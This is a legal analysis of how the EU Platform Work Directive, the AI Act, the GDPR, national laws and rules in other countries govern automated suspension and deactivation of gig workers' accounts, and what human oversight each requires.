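Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets excused it from telling CK more. The Court of Justice held that a company cannot decide this for itself and must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data. The Court also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret.

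Platforms have a reasonable argument for keeping some details of fraud detection secret, because if drivers learn that software flags detours of more than 30%, some will keep theirs just below that. But a platform can usually tell a driver which trip looked suspicious, and why, without revealing the threshold. Article 11 of the Directive contains no exception for trade secrets. Although the judgment interprets the GDPR, a court could sensibly use the same procedure in a dispute under Article 11, because Article 21 lets it order a platform to disclose confidential evidence under protective measures.

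The procedure can be too slow for a suspended driver, who needs the explanation within days. An Austrian court found against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, but the Court of Justice did not answer questions about enforcing that decision until February 2025.

### Business users and the Platform-to-Business Regulation

Article 11 excludes "business users" as defined in Regulation 2019/1150 (the Platform-to-Business Regulation), meaning traders who reach consumers through an online intermediary. A self-employed cleaner who finds private households through an app could be one, but a translator who works only for companies is not. Many Uber drivers probably fall outside the definition too, because the regulation covers only intermediaries that provide "information society services". In 2017 the Court of Justice held that an Uber service using non-professional drivers was a transport service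 instead.

The regulation gives business users some similar rights. A platform must state its reasons, including the specific facts, by the time a restriction or suspension takes effect. Before terminating its whole service to a business user, it must normally give 30 days' notice, with exceptions for legal obligations and repeated breaches of its terms. It must also run a free internal complaints system and name mediators, unless it is a small company.

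The cleaner is therefore better off than a courier in one respect, because Article 11 does not require 30 days' notice. But the regulation requires only that complaints be handled within a "reasonable" time. It provides no contact person like the one in Article 11, and it does not require the platform to fix its software after a successful complaint.

This regulation remains in force for now, but the Digital Omnibus would repeal it, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The member states' negotiating mandate still lists the repeal in its title (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*). A note by the Council of the EU (2026) describes the Commission's proposal as repealing "provisions of" the regulation, so some provisions might survive.

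Repealing the P2B Regulation would cause problems for other laws that use its definitions. Göhsl (2026) makes this point about the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*. Article 11(5) of the Platform Work Directive has the same weakness, since it uses the regulation to define the people it excludes. If the definition disappeared and legislators did not amend Article 11(5), a platform could argue that the old meaning still applied, which would leave the cleaner with neither set of rights. The cleaner would have the better argument, because Recital 49 excludes business users on the basis that the regulation's own rules on review "should prevail", and after a full repeal there would be no such rules.

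## How the EU AI Act's oversight duties compare

The AI Act covers far more workplaces than the Platform Work Directive, but it does not ban dismissal by software. It requires only that a person be able to intervene, and that duty will not apply until December 2027. From then on, an AI system that a platform uses to close accounts will have to comply with both laws.

### Which systems are high-risk

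The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which Annex III lists by purpose. Point 4 covers AI for recruitment and for decisions on promotion, termination and the terms of a working relationship. It also covers AI that monitors or evaluates people at work, or assigns tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. According to *Recital 57* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), such systems may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers.

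Faegre Drinker's legal summary, *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines include freelancers and contractors in the category, as well as employees. The Act also binds companies outside the EU if their software's output is used in the EU.

*Employment*, a European Commission page of examples, describes a tutoring platform that scores self-employed tutors on student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality. If a tutor scores below 4 out of 5 for three weeks in a row, the software suspends the account for a month. If the ratings stay low for another review period, it closes the account permanently. The Commission classes this system as high-risk because "termination" includes "any decision that deprives workers of continued engagement", whether or not the contract ends.

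The page also lists AI tools that rank self-employed service providers for customers as high-risk. So if a platform stops showing a cleaner to customers when her rating drops, she would have some protection under the AI Act without having to prove that the platform had restricted her account. Software that only tells couriers where demand will be high falls outside point 4, as long as they can ignore it without losing future work.

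Annex III is narrower than the Directive on task assignment because it covers only assignment based on personal traits or individual behaviour. A platform could argue that a program like Foodinho's, which offered orders based on vehicle, location and phone battery, uses neither. The excellence score is different because it evaluated couriers' performance, which Annex III also covers. The Directive covers both systems if they significantly affect access to work.

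Some systems listed in Annex III are not classed as high-risk because they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for somebody else's assessment. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so most software that scores workers cannot qualify for it. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification, so adding an employee at the end of the process would not be enough.

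### Duties of the provider and the deployer

The AI Act gives providers and deployers different duties, but a platform that writes and uses its own fraud software is both.

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The Directive does not expressly give overseers the power to halt the system.

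The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, although a warning made little difference to the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider may be able to offer less for a tool that suggests shifts than for one that closes accounts.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Like the Directive, it requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, and adds "the necessary support". The Act does not define support, but an overseer with 200 alerts to clear in a shift and nobody to consult would hardly have it. A company can reply that Article 26 also leaves it free to organise its own resources.

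Neither article protects an overseer from dismissal. The EU's whistleblower rules cover people who report breaches of the AI Act. They would help an overseer who told the authorities about a faulty system, but not one who lost a bonus for reversing too many closures.

The AI Act is stricter than the Directive about dangerous systems. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may threaten people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The Directive requires a platform to discontinue a system only "if appropriate".

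Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The Directive does not expressly require platforms to record who decided to close an account, so these logs could help a driver prove that software did it. But if the driver waits seven months to sue, the platform may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

A platform that buys its software should also find it easier to learn how often the software fails, because the provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy. If the platform turns a general AI product into a deactivation tool, the platform becomes the provider. The original supplier must then tell the platform about the product's known limitations and failure modes, unless the supplier has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made this duty explicit.

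### The two-person check

Remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face in a crowd with a database, is the only use for which the AI Act requires people to confirm a system's result before anyone acts on it. At least two competent people must separately verify the match. Police and border authorities are exempt where the law considers this disproportionate.

The AI Act's human verification requirement does not cover the selfies couriers take to prove their identity, because Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Under the Act, software may therefore lock a courier out without anyone looking at the photographs. The Directive's human-only rule, on its best reading, requires one person to look at them first.

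### Notice and explanation

Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. It does not give them a right to be consulted, so an employer may install the system over a union's objections unless national law gives the union more power.

A platform whose couriers are self-employed can argue that it is not an employer and that Article 26(7) does not apply. It would still have to inform the couriers themselves, because Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform anyone about whom an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions. Article 26(11) does not mention workers' representatives.

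Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a company bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must then explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. AlgoSoc argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR's right to an explanation. For a courier, Article 11 of the Directive is usually more useful because it also covers minor decisions and provides a contact person. Article 86 could matter more to an employee outside platform work whose manager followed an AI recommendation, because the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated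 decisions would probably not apply to a decision made by a human.

### A human who can intervene and a human who decides

| | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI used for the purposes in Annex III, in any workplace | Any automated system, AI or not, that a platform uses to monitor people or to take or support significant decisions |
| Who has the duties | Providers and deployers | Digital labour platforms |
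| What the human must be able to do | Understand the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it | Evaluate its effects on people and override its decisions |
| Protection of overseers | None for overriding the system | Protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
| Decisions reserved for humans | None about employment | Restriction, suspension, termination and anything equally harmful |
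| Review | No right to have the company review its decision | Written reply within two weeks; correction or compensation if the decision infringed rights |
| Workers' representatives | Must receive notice before an employer uses the system | Take part in the evaluation; also consulted on new systems that affect employees |

The main difference, shown in the row on reserved decisions, is that the AI Act requires that a human be able to intervene, while the Directive requires that a human make the decision. If a suspension takes effect while an overseer who could have stopped it is looking at another case, the platform may still meet the AI Act's oversight requirement, but it has broken the Directive because no human made the decision.

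A worker could argue that the AI Act sometimes requires a human decision too. Article 14 says oversight must be commensurate with the risks, and for software that ends people's livelihoods, a chance to reverse the result afterwards may be too little. A regulator might reasonably accept that argument for a particular system. It is harder to read Article 14 as requiring a human decision in every dismissal, because legislators expressly required prior confirmation for biometric identification and did not extend that requirement to dismissal.

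### One tutor under both laws

Suppose the tutoring platform in the Commission's example buys its scoring software from a specialist company. From December 2027, the company must supply software that lets an overseer see how a tutor got a score of 3.8, restore the tutor's account and halt automatic suspensions. The platform must appoint qualified overseers and tell tutors that it uses the system. If an overseer checks the week's suspensions every Friday and reverses the mistakes, the platform can reasonably argue that it complies with the AI Act.

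It would still break the human-only rule each time the software suspended a tutor, and probably Article 22 of the GDPR, unless one of its exceptions applied.

The platform could comply with the Directive by having the software send low-scoring tutors' files to an employee, who would read the complaints and lesson records and then decide whether to terminate the tutor. The AI Act would still apply, because the score would support decisions on termination.

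The AI Act could then also help with a weakness in the Directive, which does not expressly require the person who closes an account to have any qualifications. An employee who decides whether to follow the software's recommendation is deciding whether to disregard or override its output, which Article 14 describes as part of oversight. A tutor could therefore argue that the platform has assigned oversight to that employee, who must have competence, training, authority and support. The platform might answer that its official overseer is somebody else, but that answer would be weak if that person never saw individual cases.

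### Software that is not AI

The AI Act applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, such as a prediction or a decision. Recital 12 excludes systems that carry out rules defined entirely by people. Foodinho's automatic block on couriers who held too much cash followed such a rule, so the AI Act would not apply to it, but the Directive would require a human to impose the block.

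A simple score is harder to classify. Foodinho's staff chose the weights in the excellence score and the computer did the arithmetic, so it was probably not AI. Yet the tutor's score in the Commission's example also combines a few ratings and records, and the Commission assumes that the system is AI.

A system can fall under the Act even if people wrote its rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI added an annex that lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI. The annex is used to classify the bodies that assess AI systems and does not change the definition of AI, but it supports treating a program that draws inferences from hundreds of rules as AI. A platform also cannot avoid the Act by attaching a fixed rule to a trained model. If a model produces a fraud score and a one-line rule closes every account above 90, the model is still AI intended for decisions on termination.

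A platform gains little by replacing its AI with fixed thresholds, since the Directive covers both. An ordinary employer that did the same could avoid all the duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. Workers might find a fixed threshold easier to understand, but it could be just as harsh.

### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. A separate Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, is still a proposal.

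Many existing systems will remain exempt from the Act's high-risk duties after December 2027. The duties apply to a system put on the market or into service before that date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A platform could therefore introduce deactivation software in November 2027 and use it for years without complying with Article 26. Fraud software changes often, which limits the value of this exemption, but companies and regulators may disagree about whether retraining a model on new data significantly changes its design.

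The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy. This article has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI, not just high-risk systems. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures "to support the development" of it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty includes people who operate AI on a company's behalf, such as agents at an outside call centre. A short course might satisfy Article 4, but it would not by itself satisfy the Directive or Article 26(2), whose requirements for overseers the Omnibus did not change.

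The new Article 4a may also help platforms test for discrimination. It allows deployers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a does not expressly set aside the Directive's ban on using automated systems to infer such characteristics, so a platform would be safer using information that couriers had supplied for the purpose.

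artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the right to an explanation, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An employee could argue that Annex III already identifies those systems well enough for the right to apply. The employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, and this argument seems slightly stronger.

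Guidance on oversight is also incomplete. The European Commission's May 2026 *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* help companies work out whether a system is high-risk but do not explain how to oversee it. The Omnibus requires further guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, among others, but sets no deadline for them. Technical standards, which give providers a recognised way to show compliance, have fallen behind schedule, and legislators cited this as a reason for the postponement. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

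### A warehouse employee

The human-only rule does not protect a parcel packer in an ordinary warehouse, because her employer is not a digital labour platform. Suppose her scanner records 92 items an hour against a target of 110 for three weeks, and a program then sends her a dismissal letter. Counting items is not AI, so the AI Act would not apply even after December 2027. She would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and on national dismissal law, which in many countries entitles her to a hearing before she is dismissed.

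She has less protection if software reduces her hours. One of the Commission's examples is a retail or logistics company whose AI ranks workers for each shift by punctuality, customer or manager ratings, and how often they accept shifts. Workers near the bottom get less important shifts, possibly fewer of them, and lower variable pay. Anyone who declines a priority offer also falls in the ranking. The Commission classes this system as high-risk, so from December 2027 the employer must inform the workers and appoint a qualified overseer. But no human will have to decide that she loses her Saturday shifts. A courier in the same position could at least argue that the platform had restricted access to assignments.

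*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October survey in which 42% of small and mid-sized EU companies said they used AI or algorithmic management. About 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses. The figures do not show how many companies let software make decisions without a manager.

Aloisi and De Stefano also argue that data protection law is not designed to deal with everything that makes algorithmic management harmful. An employer can process scanner data lawfully and still set a target that exhausts workers.

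### The proposed Quality Jobs Act

In November 2025, members of the European Parliament called for new rules on algorithmic management at work. Parliament cannot propose EU legislation, so it depended on the Commission to act. The Commission had already announced a Quality Jobs Act that September, and it consulted employers and unions on algorithmic management, among other topics.

The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) reports that 12 trade unions and 22 employers' organisations answered the first round, in December 2025 and January 2026. In the second round, from 20 July to 28 September, the Commission asked, among other things, how to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred".

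The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) called in its January reply for binding EU legislation on algorithmic management. According to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, ETUC welcomed the second round in July but said the Commission's ideas were not ambitious enough. ETUC objected in particular to voluntary measures, which it believed would not bring the change workers urgently need.

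Employers can reasonably object that the EU has just postponed the AI Act's duties because compliance was more burdensome than expected, and that a further law would regulate some of the same software before anybody knew how well those duties worked. This objection is less persuasive for fixed rules like the warehouse target, which the AI Act will never cover, and for older systems that stay exempt. Article 2(11) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allows laws more favourable to workers.

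Aloisi and De Stefano want the new act to cover all sectors and technologies. Employers would have to assess a system's risks before introducing it and suspend it if it proved harmful, and workers would have an enforceable right to independent human review. They also want collective bargaining over how these systems are designed and introduced, because a union has no real influence if it hears about a system shortly before it is installed. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. The result is encouraging for employers worried about cost, though three firms are a small sample.

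Drafts of the proposed act had leaked by 9 December 2026. One would ban algorithms from firing workers, let unions request reviews of flawed systems and provide compensation for harm, according to Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026). Stanciuc (*Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*, 2026) reports that the Commission was due to present the proposal on 15 December and could still change the text. A draft would also have member states keep employers' use of algorithmic management proportionate, in consultation with unions and employers' groups.

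A ban on dismissal by algorithm would stop software from firing a warehouse employee by automatic letter. If the ban covered only dismissal, software could still take away her shifts. The Platform Work Directive's human-only rule is broader, since it also covers restrictions and suspensions. Lawmakers would also have to settle whether a manager who signs every letter the software drafts has really made the decision.

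Five years passed between the Commission's proposal for the Platform Work Directive and the deadline for national laws to implement it. At the same pace, the new ban, if it survives, would not apply in warehouses until the end of 2031.

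## National laws in the EU and rules elsewhere

The Platform Work Directive requires EU governments to write its rules into national law, so a courier's protection depends on whether and how their country has done so. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026), who summarises a count by the news site EUobserver. Outside the EU, few rules require a person to make the initial decision. Most require a person to review it, and some require only that workers can contact a person.

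### The four countries that met the deadline

Italy's Legislative Decree 208/2026 took effect on the day of the deadline. According to Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026), the decree allows a platform to deactivate a courier's account only after a human has intervened, and makes a deactivation decided by an automated system void. The Directive requires a platform to correct a decision that infringes a courier's rights, or to offer compensation if it cannot, but does not make the decision void. In Italy, if software closes an account and an employee confirms the closure a week later, the first closure has no legal effect, so the courier can claim that the account should have stayed open all week. An employed courier could normally ask for that week's wages. A freelance courier paid by the order would have to estimate the loss, probably from earlier weeks.

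The decree's phrase "human intervention" is looser than the Directive's "taken by a human being", so a platform might argue that a quick approval is enough. But Italian courts must interpret the decree in line with the Directive as far as they can, which counts against that argument.

The Italian rules on oversight follow the Directive closely. Platforms must use trained staff with the authority to change or cancel decisions. If the software discriminates or violates rights, the platform must correct it or, in the most serious cases, switch it off. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lavoro* reported that the July draft applied wherever the platform was based and covered employees, the self-employed and people on *co.co.co.* contracts, an Italian category between the two. Such a law would cover Foodinho's couriers however the company classified them.

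Lithuania's parliament voted on 1 December, by 93 to 3 with 10 abstentions, to amend the Labour Code. Platforms will have to ensure proper human oversight of automated decisions and tell people more about how the systems affect their work, according to the parliament's press release, published as ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. Laurynas Šedvydis, who chairs the parliament's human rights committee, said the country was going slightly beyond the minimum. The changes apply from January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*, a month after the Directive's deadline of 2 December for national laws to be in force.

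Slovakia's parliament approved its law in September, as Teraz.sk's *Podmienky práce pre digitálne platformy sa sprísnia* (2026) reported. In Estonia, platforms must explain how automated decisions affect workers, and workers gain more opportunity to contest those decisions, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026).

A national law could give couriers rights to oversight and an explanation but still fail to satisfy Article 10(5) because it lets software close their accounts. The European Commission will therefore have to check separately whether each law includes the human-only rule and requires overseers to have competence, training and authority.

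### Italy's 72-hour exception

Sky TG24 reports one exception to the Italian rule. Software may deactivate an account by itself for up to 72 hours for security reasons, such as preventing fraud or blocking unauthorised access. The Directive has no such exception, even for short suspensions.

Italy's position is strongest when somebody has stolen a courier's password. Blocking the account then protects the courier and locks out someone who has no right to use it. A government could reasonably say that this does not restrict the courier's work until the courier asks for the account back. Suspected fraud is different because the courier is the suspect. If the software blocks an honest courier at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the courier may be unable to work until 6 p.m. on Monday and miss both weekend dinner shifts. Under Foodinho's former scoring system, missing those shifts could also have lowered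 the courier's score for the following weeks.

The exception would not cover most of the blocks that Foodinho's software used to impose. Missing a training course or holding too much of customers' cash is not obviously a security matter, so a person would have to decide on those blocks from the start. Foodinho also suspended couriers suspected of fraud while it gave them six days to answer. Under the decree, software could impose at most the first three days. A court should treat consecutive 72-hour blocks over the same suspicion as one suspension, because otherwise a platform could avoid the limit by starting a new block whenever the old one ends.

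The exception might give platforms more freedom under the GDPR. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions that national law authorises, if that law provides suitable safeguards. If a courier relied on the Dutch authority's finding that Uber's temporary blocks needed a human decision, a platform could cite the decree as the authorisation. The courier could reply that Italian law cannot authorise what the Directive forbids. An Italian court could refer that dispute to the Court of Justice, and the Commission could bring a case against Italy even if no courier sued.

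### The countries without a complete law

Simet and Bacciarelli report that, on 1 December, about half of the countries that had not yet adopted laws were debating legislation, while eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Haász reports that Malta and Cyprus already have laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have implemented parts of the Directive. Employment status protects workers under dismissal law, but it does not stop software from temporarily blocking their accounts.

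In Germany, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, called on the federal government to present a bill before the deadline. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, report that the Bundesrat saw an "urgent need for action" and suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Direct employment would also make it easier to establish who took a decision. When a courier works for a subcontractor, the platform's software may cut off the courier's access to the app, and the subcontractor, which never saw the data, may then send the dismissal letter.

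German employees already have an unusual protection against dismissal by an app. The Civil Code requires written notice of dismissal and excludes electronic form, so a dismissal by e-mail or app message is invalid and a person has to sign a letter. That person need not have examined the case, however, and the requirement does not apply to a temporary block.

France was still drafting its law when its labour minister said that the country would miss the deadline. Agreements that platforms and workers' representatives signed in 2023 give self-employed drivers and couriers there some protection by regulating how platforms suspend and end their contracts. Spain's 2021 "rider law" presumes that delivery couriers are employees and gives works councils information about the algorithms that affect working conditions. Neither the French agreements nor the Spanish law covers all platform work.

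Other governments have draft laws. Poland's *Ustawa o wykonywaniu pracy za pośrednictwem cyfrowych platform pracy*, a draft act dated 6 August 2026, would regulate what information platforms must provide and how authorities establish employment status. The Czech bill lists human oversight of algorithms among its aims, according to epravo.cz, and its drafters had planned for most of it to apply from 1 December. *Delivery workers demand stronger protections* (Simits, 2026) reports that 14 delivery workers' unions in Greece asked the labour ministry in October for transparent algorithms and an end to platforms "hiding behind contractors".

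Stawiska reports that unions fear some countries will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law. Under Article 26, the Directive is not a valid ground for reducing the general level of protection that platform workers already have. This would help a union challenge a government that claimed the Directive required a cut in protection, but would help less if the government gave a separate reason, such as the cost to small businesses.

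On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times. The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice. Simet and Bacciarelli note that in 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive protecting whistleblowers, and Spain €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day for its delay over a directive on work-life balance. Such fines put pressure on governments but come slowly. Germany's fine came more than three years after the whistleblower deadline, and none of the money went to workers.

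### What a courier can rely on in the meantime

Suppose software closes the account of a self-employed courier in Berlin a week after the deadline. Article 10(5) clearly requires a human being to take such a decision and, unlike the article's first two paragraphs, does not mention member states. The courier still cannot enforce it directly against the platform, because the Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company, even after the deadline. The courier could rely on a sufficiently clear provision against the state or a body it controls, but few platforms are state-controlled.

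The Directive can still influence the case because, under *Marleasing* (1990), national courts must interpret existing law in line with a directive as far as possible. If the courier's contract allows suspension "for good cause", a German court might hold that a suspension that no human had considered did not meet the general legal standards for such clauses. But the court could not rewrite a statute that clearly allowed the suspension.

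The courier could also sue Germany. In *Francovich* (1991), the Court of Justice held that a state must compensate people for losses caused by its failure to carry out a directive. The Court ruled in *Dillenkofer* (1996) that taking no measures by the deadline is a serious enough breach for a state to be liable. But the courier must still show that the missing law caused the loss, which is difficult if the platform says that an employee would have closed the account anyway. Few people would sue a government over a week's earnings of €400, although a union might finance a test case.

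For most couriers, the GDPR will therefore be more useful than the Directive until national laws take effect. It applies directly to private companies in every member state, and the Dutch fine on Uber shows that an authority can punish automated suspensions without the Directive. But it allows platforms exceptions that Article 10(5) of the Directive does not.

### Who supervises platforms and what they can be fined

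Article 24 of the EU directive makes data protection authorities responsible for enforcing Articles 7 to 11 "as far as data-protection matters are concerned". Labour inspectorates and other authorities handle the rest, and both groups must cooperate and exchange information where relevant.

A data protection authority can probably enforce Article 10(5), although a platform might argue that who decides on a termination is a question of labour law. Recital 17 extends the Directive's rules on algorithmic management to the self-employed because those rules concern personal data, and Article 10(5) covers the self-employed. The authority could therefore investigate whether a person made the decision, but the labour courts would still decide whether a courier's rudeness justified dismissal.

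The maximum fine for breaches of Articles 7 to 11 is the GDPR's higher maximum, which is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The 4% figure sets the limit for a company as large as Uber. A platform with an annual turnover of €10 million could be fined up to twice that amount, although the fine must still be proportionate.

Member states must also set their own penalties, which have to reflect the breach's seriousness, its duration and the number of workers affected. Italy's fines range from €3,000 to €10,000. They can reach €60,000 when a breach affects at least 50 workers and concerns a sensitive matter such as pay or dismissal, according to Sky TG24. These amounts are too low to deter a large platform. A single €60,000 fine covering all 6,369 accounts that Foodinho deactivated in 2022 would have come to about €9.40 an account. In Italy, the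 deterrent would come from data protection fines, as Foodinho's €5 million fine under the GDPR suggests.

Cross-border cases will be difficult while so few countries have laws. Article 24 adopts the GDPR's supervision system, in which the authority where a company has its main European establishment usually leads. An Uber driver in Bratislava can rely on a Slovak law, but Uber's lead authority is Dutch, and the Netherlands missed the deadline. The Dutch authority can apply the GDPR, but it is unclear whether it could fine Uber for breaking a Slovak rule. The driver could still go to the Slovak courts.

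Article 19 requires member states to let representatives, and organisations with a legitimate interest, take part in court or administrative proceedings to enforce the Directive, so individuals will not always have to bring cases themselves. This could matter most for short blocks, which may affect thousands of couriers but cost each one too little to justify a lawsuit.

### The International Labour Organization's convention

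The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work in June 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli say the convention would set global minimum standards for gig workers.

Under the draft that delegates had prepared in 2025, states were to ensure that workers could get a written explanation of automated decisions affecting their conditions or access to work, and a human review of the most serious ones, including suspensions and deactivations. States were also to prohibit suspensions and deactivations on discriminatory, arbitrary or otherwise unjustified grounds. The draft was weaker than the Directive in that a country could let software close an account, provided the worker could then get a human review. But its ban on unjustified deactivations also covered decisions made by humans,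 whose grounds Article 10(5) does not restrict.

An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and Simet and Bacciarelli were still urging governments to ratify this one in December 2026. ILO conventions normally enter into force 12 months after two countries have ratified them, so this one could not bind any country before the middle of 2027. The ILO's convention on violence and harassment at work, adopted in June 2019, took two years to enter into force.

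### What a human must do under different rules

The rules below differ mainly in how much a platform's software may do before a person becomes involved, for example after it flags a worker for suspected fraud.

| Place | What a human must do | What software may do alone | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive | Take the decision | Flag the case and recommend an outcome | Four countries have adopted laws |
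| Italy | Intervene before deactivation | Block the account for up to 72 hours for security | In force |
| United Kingdom | Intervene if the worker asks | Close the account, with limits on the use of sensitive data | In force |
| Australia | Consider the worker's answer before final deactivation | Flag the case; short suspensions on specified grounds are exempt from unfairness claims | In force |
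| Seattle, for delivery and other app-based work | Review the deactivation | Flag the case | In force |
| California's privacy rules | Hear an appeal, if the company does not offer an opt-out | Close the account | Existing users must comply from January 2027 |
| Karnataka | Answer workers' questions | Recommend or make the decision, subject to notice and written reasons | In force |

### The United Kingdom

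Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with four new articles, which have applied since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

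This definition helps drivers when a decision rests heavily on profiling. If an employee closes an account because of a fraud score of 91 and has little else to go on, that reliance on the score is a reason to treat the employee's involvement as token. But the definition does not mention the employee's competence, time or authority to change the result. Ministers may make regulations stating which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, and these could raise the standard or accept a process that courts might have rejected.

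The decision may be lawful even if the driver proves that nobody was meaningfully involved. A British platform no longer has to show that automation was necessary for its contract, but it must tell the driver about the decision and let the driver respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Uber's argument that drivers can dispute a suspension would therefore be stronger under British law than it was in the Dutch case, where it was no defence to the authority's main finding.

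Britain has largely kept the GDPR's stricter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data that identify someone. A driver locked out after failing a facial recognition check may therefore have a better claim than one locked out for taking a suspicious route.

UK law already allows software to immediately suspend a driver accused of assault, so it needs no special exception for safety. Its weakness is that it gives an innocent driver little protection afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers", a status that brings the minimum wage and paid holiday but not protection from unfair dismissal. A driver can insist that a person review the case, but has no general right under dismissal law to have a tribunal decide whether the reason was good enough.

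### Australia

Australian law focuses on whether a deactivation was fair. Since February 2025, "employee-like" workers (certain contractors with little bargaining power or independence) have been able to challenge an unfair deactivation before the Fair Work Commission. They must normally have worked regularly through the platform for at least six months, earn less than a set threshold and apply within 21 days. The Commission can order the platform to restore access and make up lost pay.

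Australia's Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code sets out the procedure for deactivating workers. In the Ayyub case, the full bench ruled that a human must weigh the considerations in the code, which brings Australia close to the EU's human-only rule for final deactivations. The code also requires platforms to consider a worker's answer before deactivating them, which goes further than Article 10(5).

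Australian law protects workers less than the Directive does against measures short of deactivation. A restriction counts as deactivation only if the person can no longer work through the platform, or if the change is so great that it has the same effect. Hiding a courier's weekend slots would probably not qualify, but the Directive's definition of a restriction covers it.

As an exception, a suspension of up to seven business days is not unfair if the platform believes on reasonable grounds that it is needed, for example, to protect people's safety or deal with suspected fraud. That is more than twice as long as Italy's 72 hours. It is hard to see how a platform could reasonably believe this about a driver if no human had reviewed the case. A passenger's detailed report of an assault would easily justify a suspension, but an unexplained score might not.

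The workers who regained their accounts through the Commission won mostly because of rules on evidence and fairness. A country that copied only the EU's requirement of a human decision would avoid many of these disputes but give drivers fewer ways to win.

### Seattle and New York

Seattle's first deactivation law covered ride-hailing drivers, who now come under Washington State's system. A second city ordinance has protected other app-based workers, such as meal couriers, since January 2025. It requires companies to base deactivations on reasonable written policies, investigate fairly and have a person review each deactivation. They must also give the worker the records behind the decision and a way to challenge it.

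A company must normally give 14 days' notice, but it can act immediately in cases of egregious misconduct, such as assault or theft. Because this exception removes the delay that would endanger customers, Uber could hardly object to such a rule on safety grounds. The exception leaves the other protections largely in place.

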